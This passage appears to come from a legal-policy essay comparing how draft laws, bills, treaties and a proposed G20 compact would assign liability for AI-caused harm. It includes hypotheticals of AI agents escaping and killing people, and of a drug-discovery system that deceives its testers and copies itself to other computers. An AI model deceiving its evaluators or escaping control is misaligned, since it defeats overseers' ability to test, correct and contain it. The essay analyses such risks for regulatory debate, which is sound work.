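| The sect asks for a recipe | Guilty if they intended mass harm | Unclear, because asking may not amount to an attempt | No liability without harm |
| The institute tests a model | Not guilty | Not guilty | No liability without harm |
| Agents escape and 60 people die | Company guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Probably nobody guilty | Developer pays if critical infrastructure was significantly disrupted; 60 deaths are too few |
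| A stranger misuses published weights | Firm guilty if it unreasonably took a known risk | Stranger guilty; firm probably not | Developer pays if the harm was foreseeable |
| A cyber unit disables a grid | Officers guilty, except for lawful acts of war | Officers guilty of attacking infrastructure | Developer of the model may have to pay |

The model law has little effect on developers because most of its offences require a criminal purpose. Under Article 13, an AI system's autonomy is no excuse, but prosecutors must still prove that purpose. Article 11 exempts dual-use technology and covers only tools whose "sole purpose" is criminal, so it would not cover a general-purpose model. Article 20 also protects providers that did not know about the crime. These limits make sense in a law aimed mainly at fraudsters and traffickers. The law's definition of an organised criminal group, taken from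 a United Nations convention, requires the group to seek a financial or other material benefit, so it might not cover a sect that wanted only to start a pandemic.

The Future of Life Institute's bill covers nearly the opposite of the sample offence. It holds the developer liable regardless of fault and exempts users, though other laws still apply to them. It counts deaths over twelve months as well as in a single event, so a developer whose model caused ten deaths a month would pass the threshold of 100. The bill excludes models designed for a single task, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules. The sample offence would cover anyone who used that program to make a poison.

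Anthropic has proposed regulating the model directly. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company's draft would let the American government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Officials would not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, so they could stop the firm that had the written warning before it published its weights, which is better than prosecuting it a year later.

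### A dangerous system built with good intentions

Suppose a laboratory trains a system to find new medicines. It passes every required test, and the company keeps the weights secret and takes every precaution engineers know of. The system deceives its testers, copies itself to other computers and kills millions of people.

No one would be guilty even under the revised draft, because no person used the system for a listed act or knowingly took an unreasonable risk, and the company can prove it took precautions. Legislators could remove the precautions defence, but the threat of punishment would do little to deter people who believed their system was safe.

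The risk of extinction from a misaligned system is the main reason some people want to ban development. Scher and colleagues propose halting it because they fear this as well as misuse. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* extends the ban to work that leads towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would bar states from developing AI above a set limit on computing power and require regulation above a separate "Danger Threshold". Some people in the industry support the aim. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors of the American bill that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, the Los Angeles Times reported.

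A development ban covers well-meaning laboratories because it does not depend on intent. But it also restricts researchers whose systems would never have hurt anyone. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, would restrict even work on approaches to AI other than machine learning.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest an intermediate system in which states would license higher-risk AI, confine very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory, and prohibit AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until safety measures were sufficient. The medicine project might then have gone ahead only in the joint laboratory, with other governments watching. But officials would have had to recognise the danger before training began, which the project's own engineers did not do.

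Britain's latest proposal relies on supervision. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would check developers' work. The announcement includes no new crimes or ban on development. Independent checks might have caught the deception the laboratory's tests missed, but only if the outside experts had better tests.
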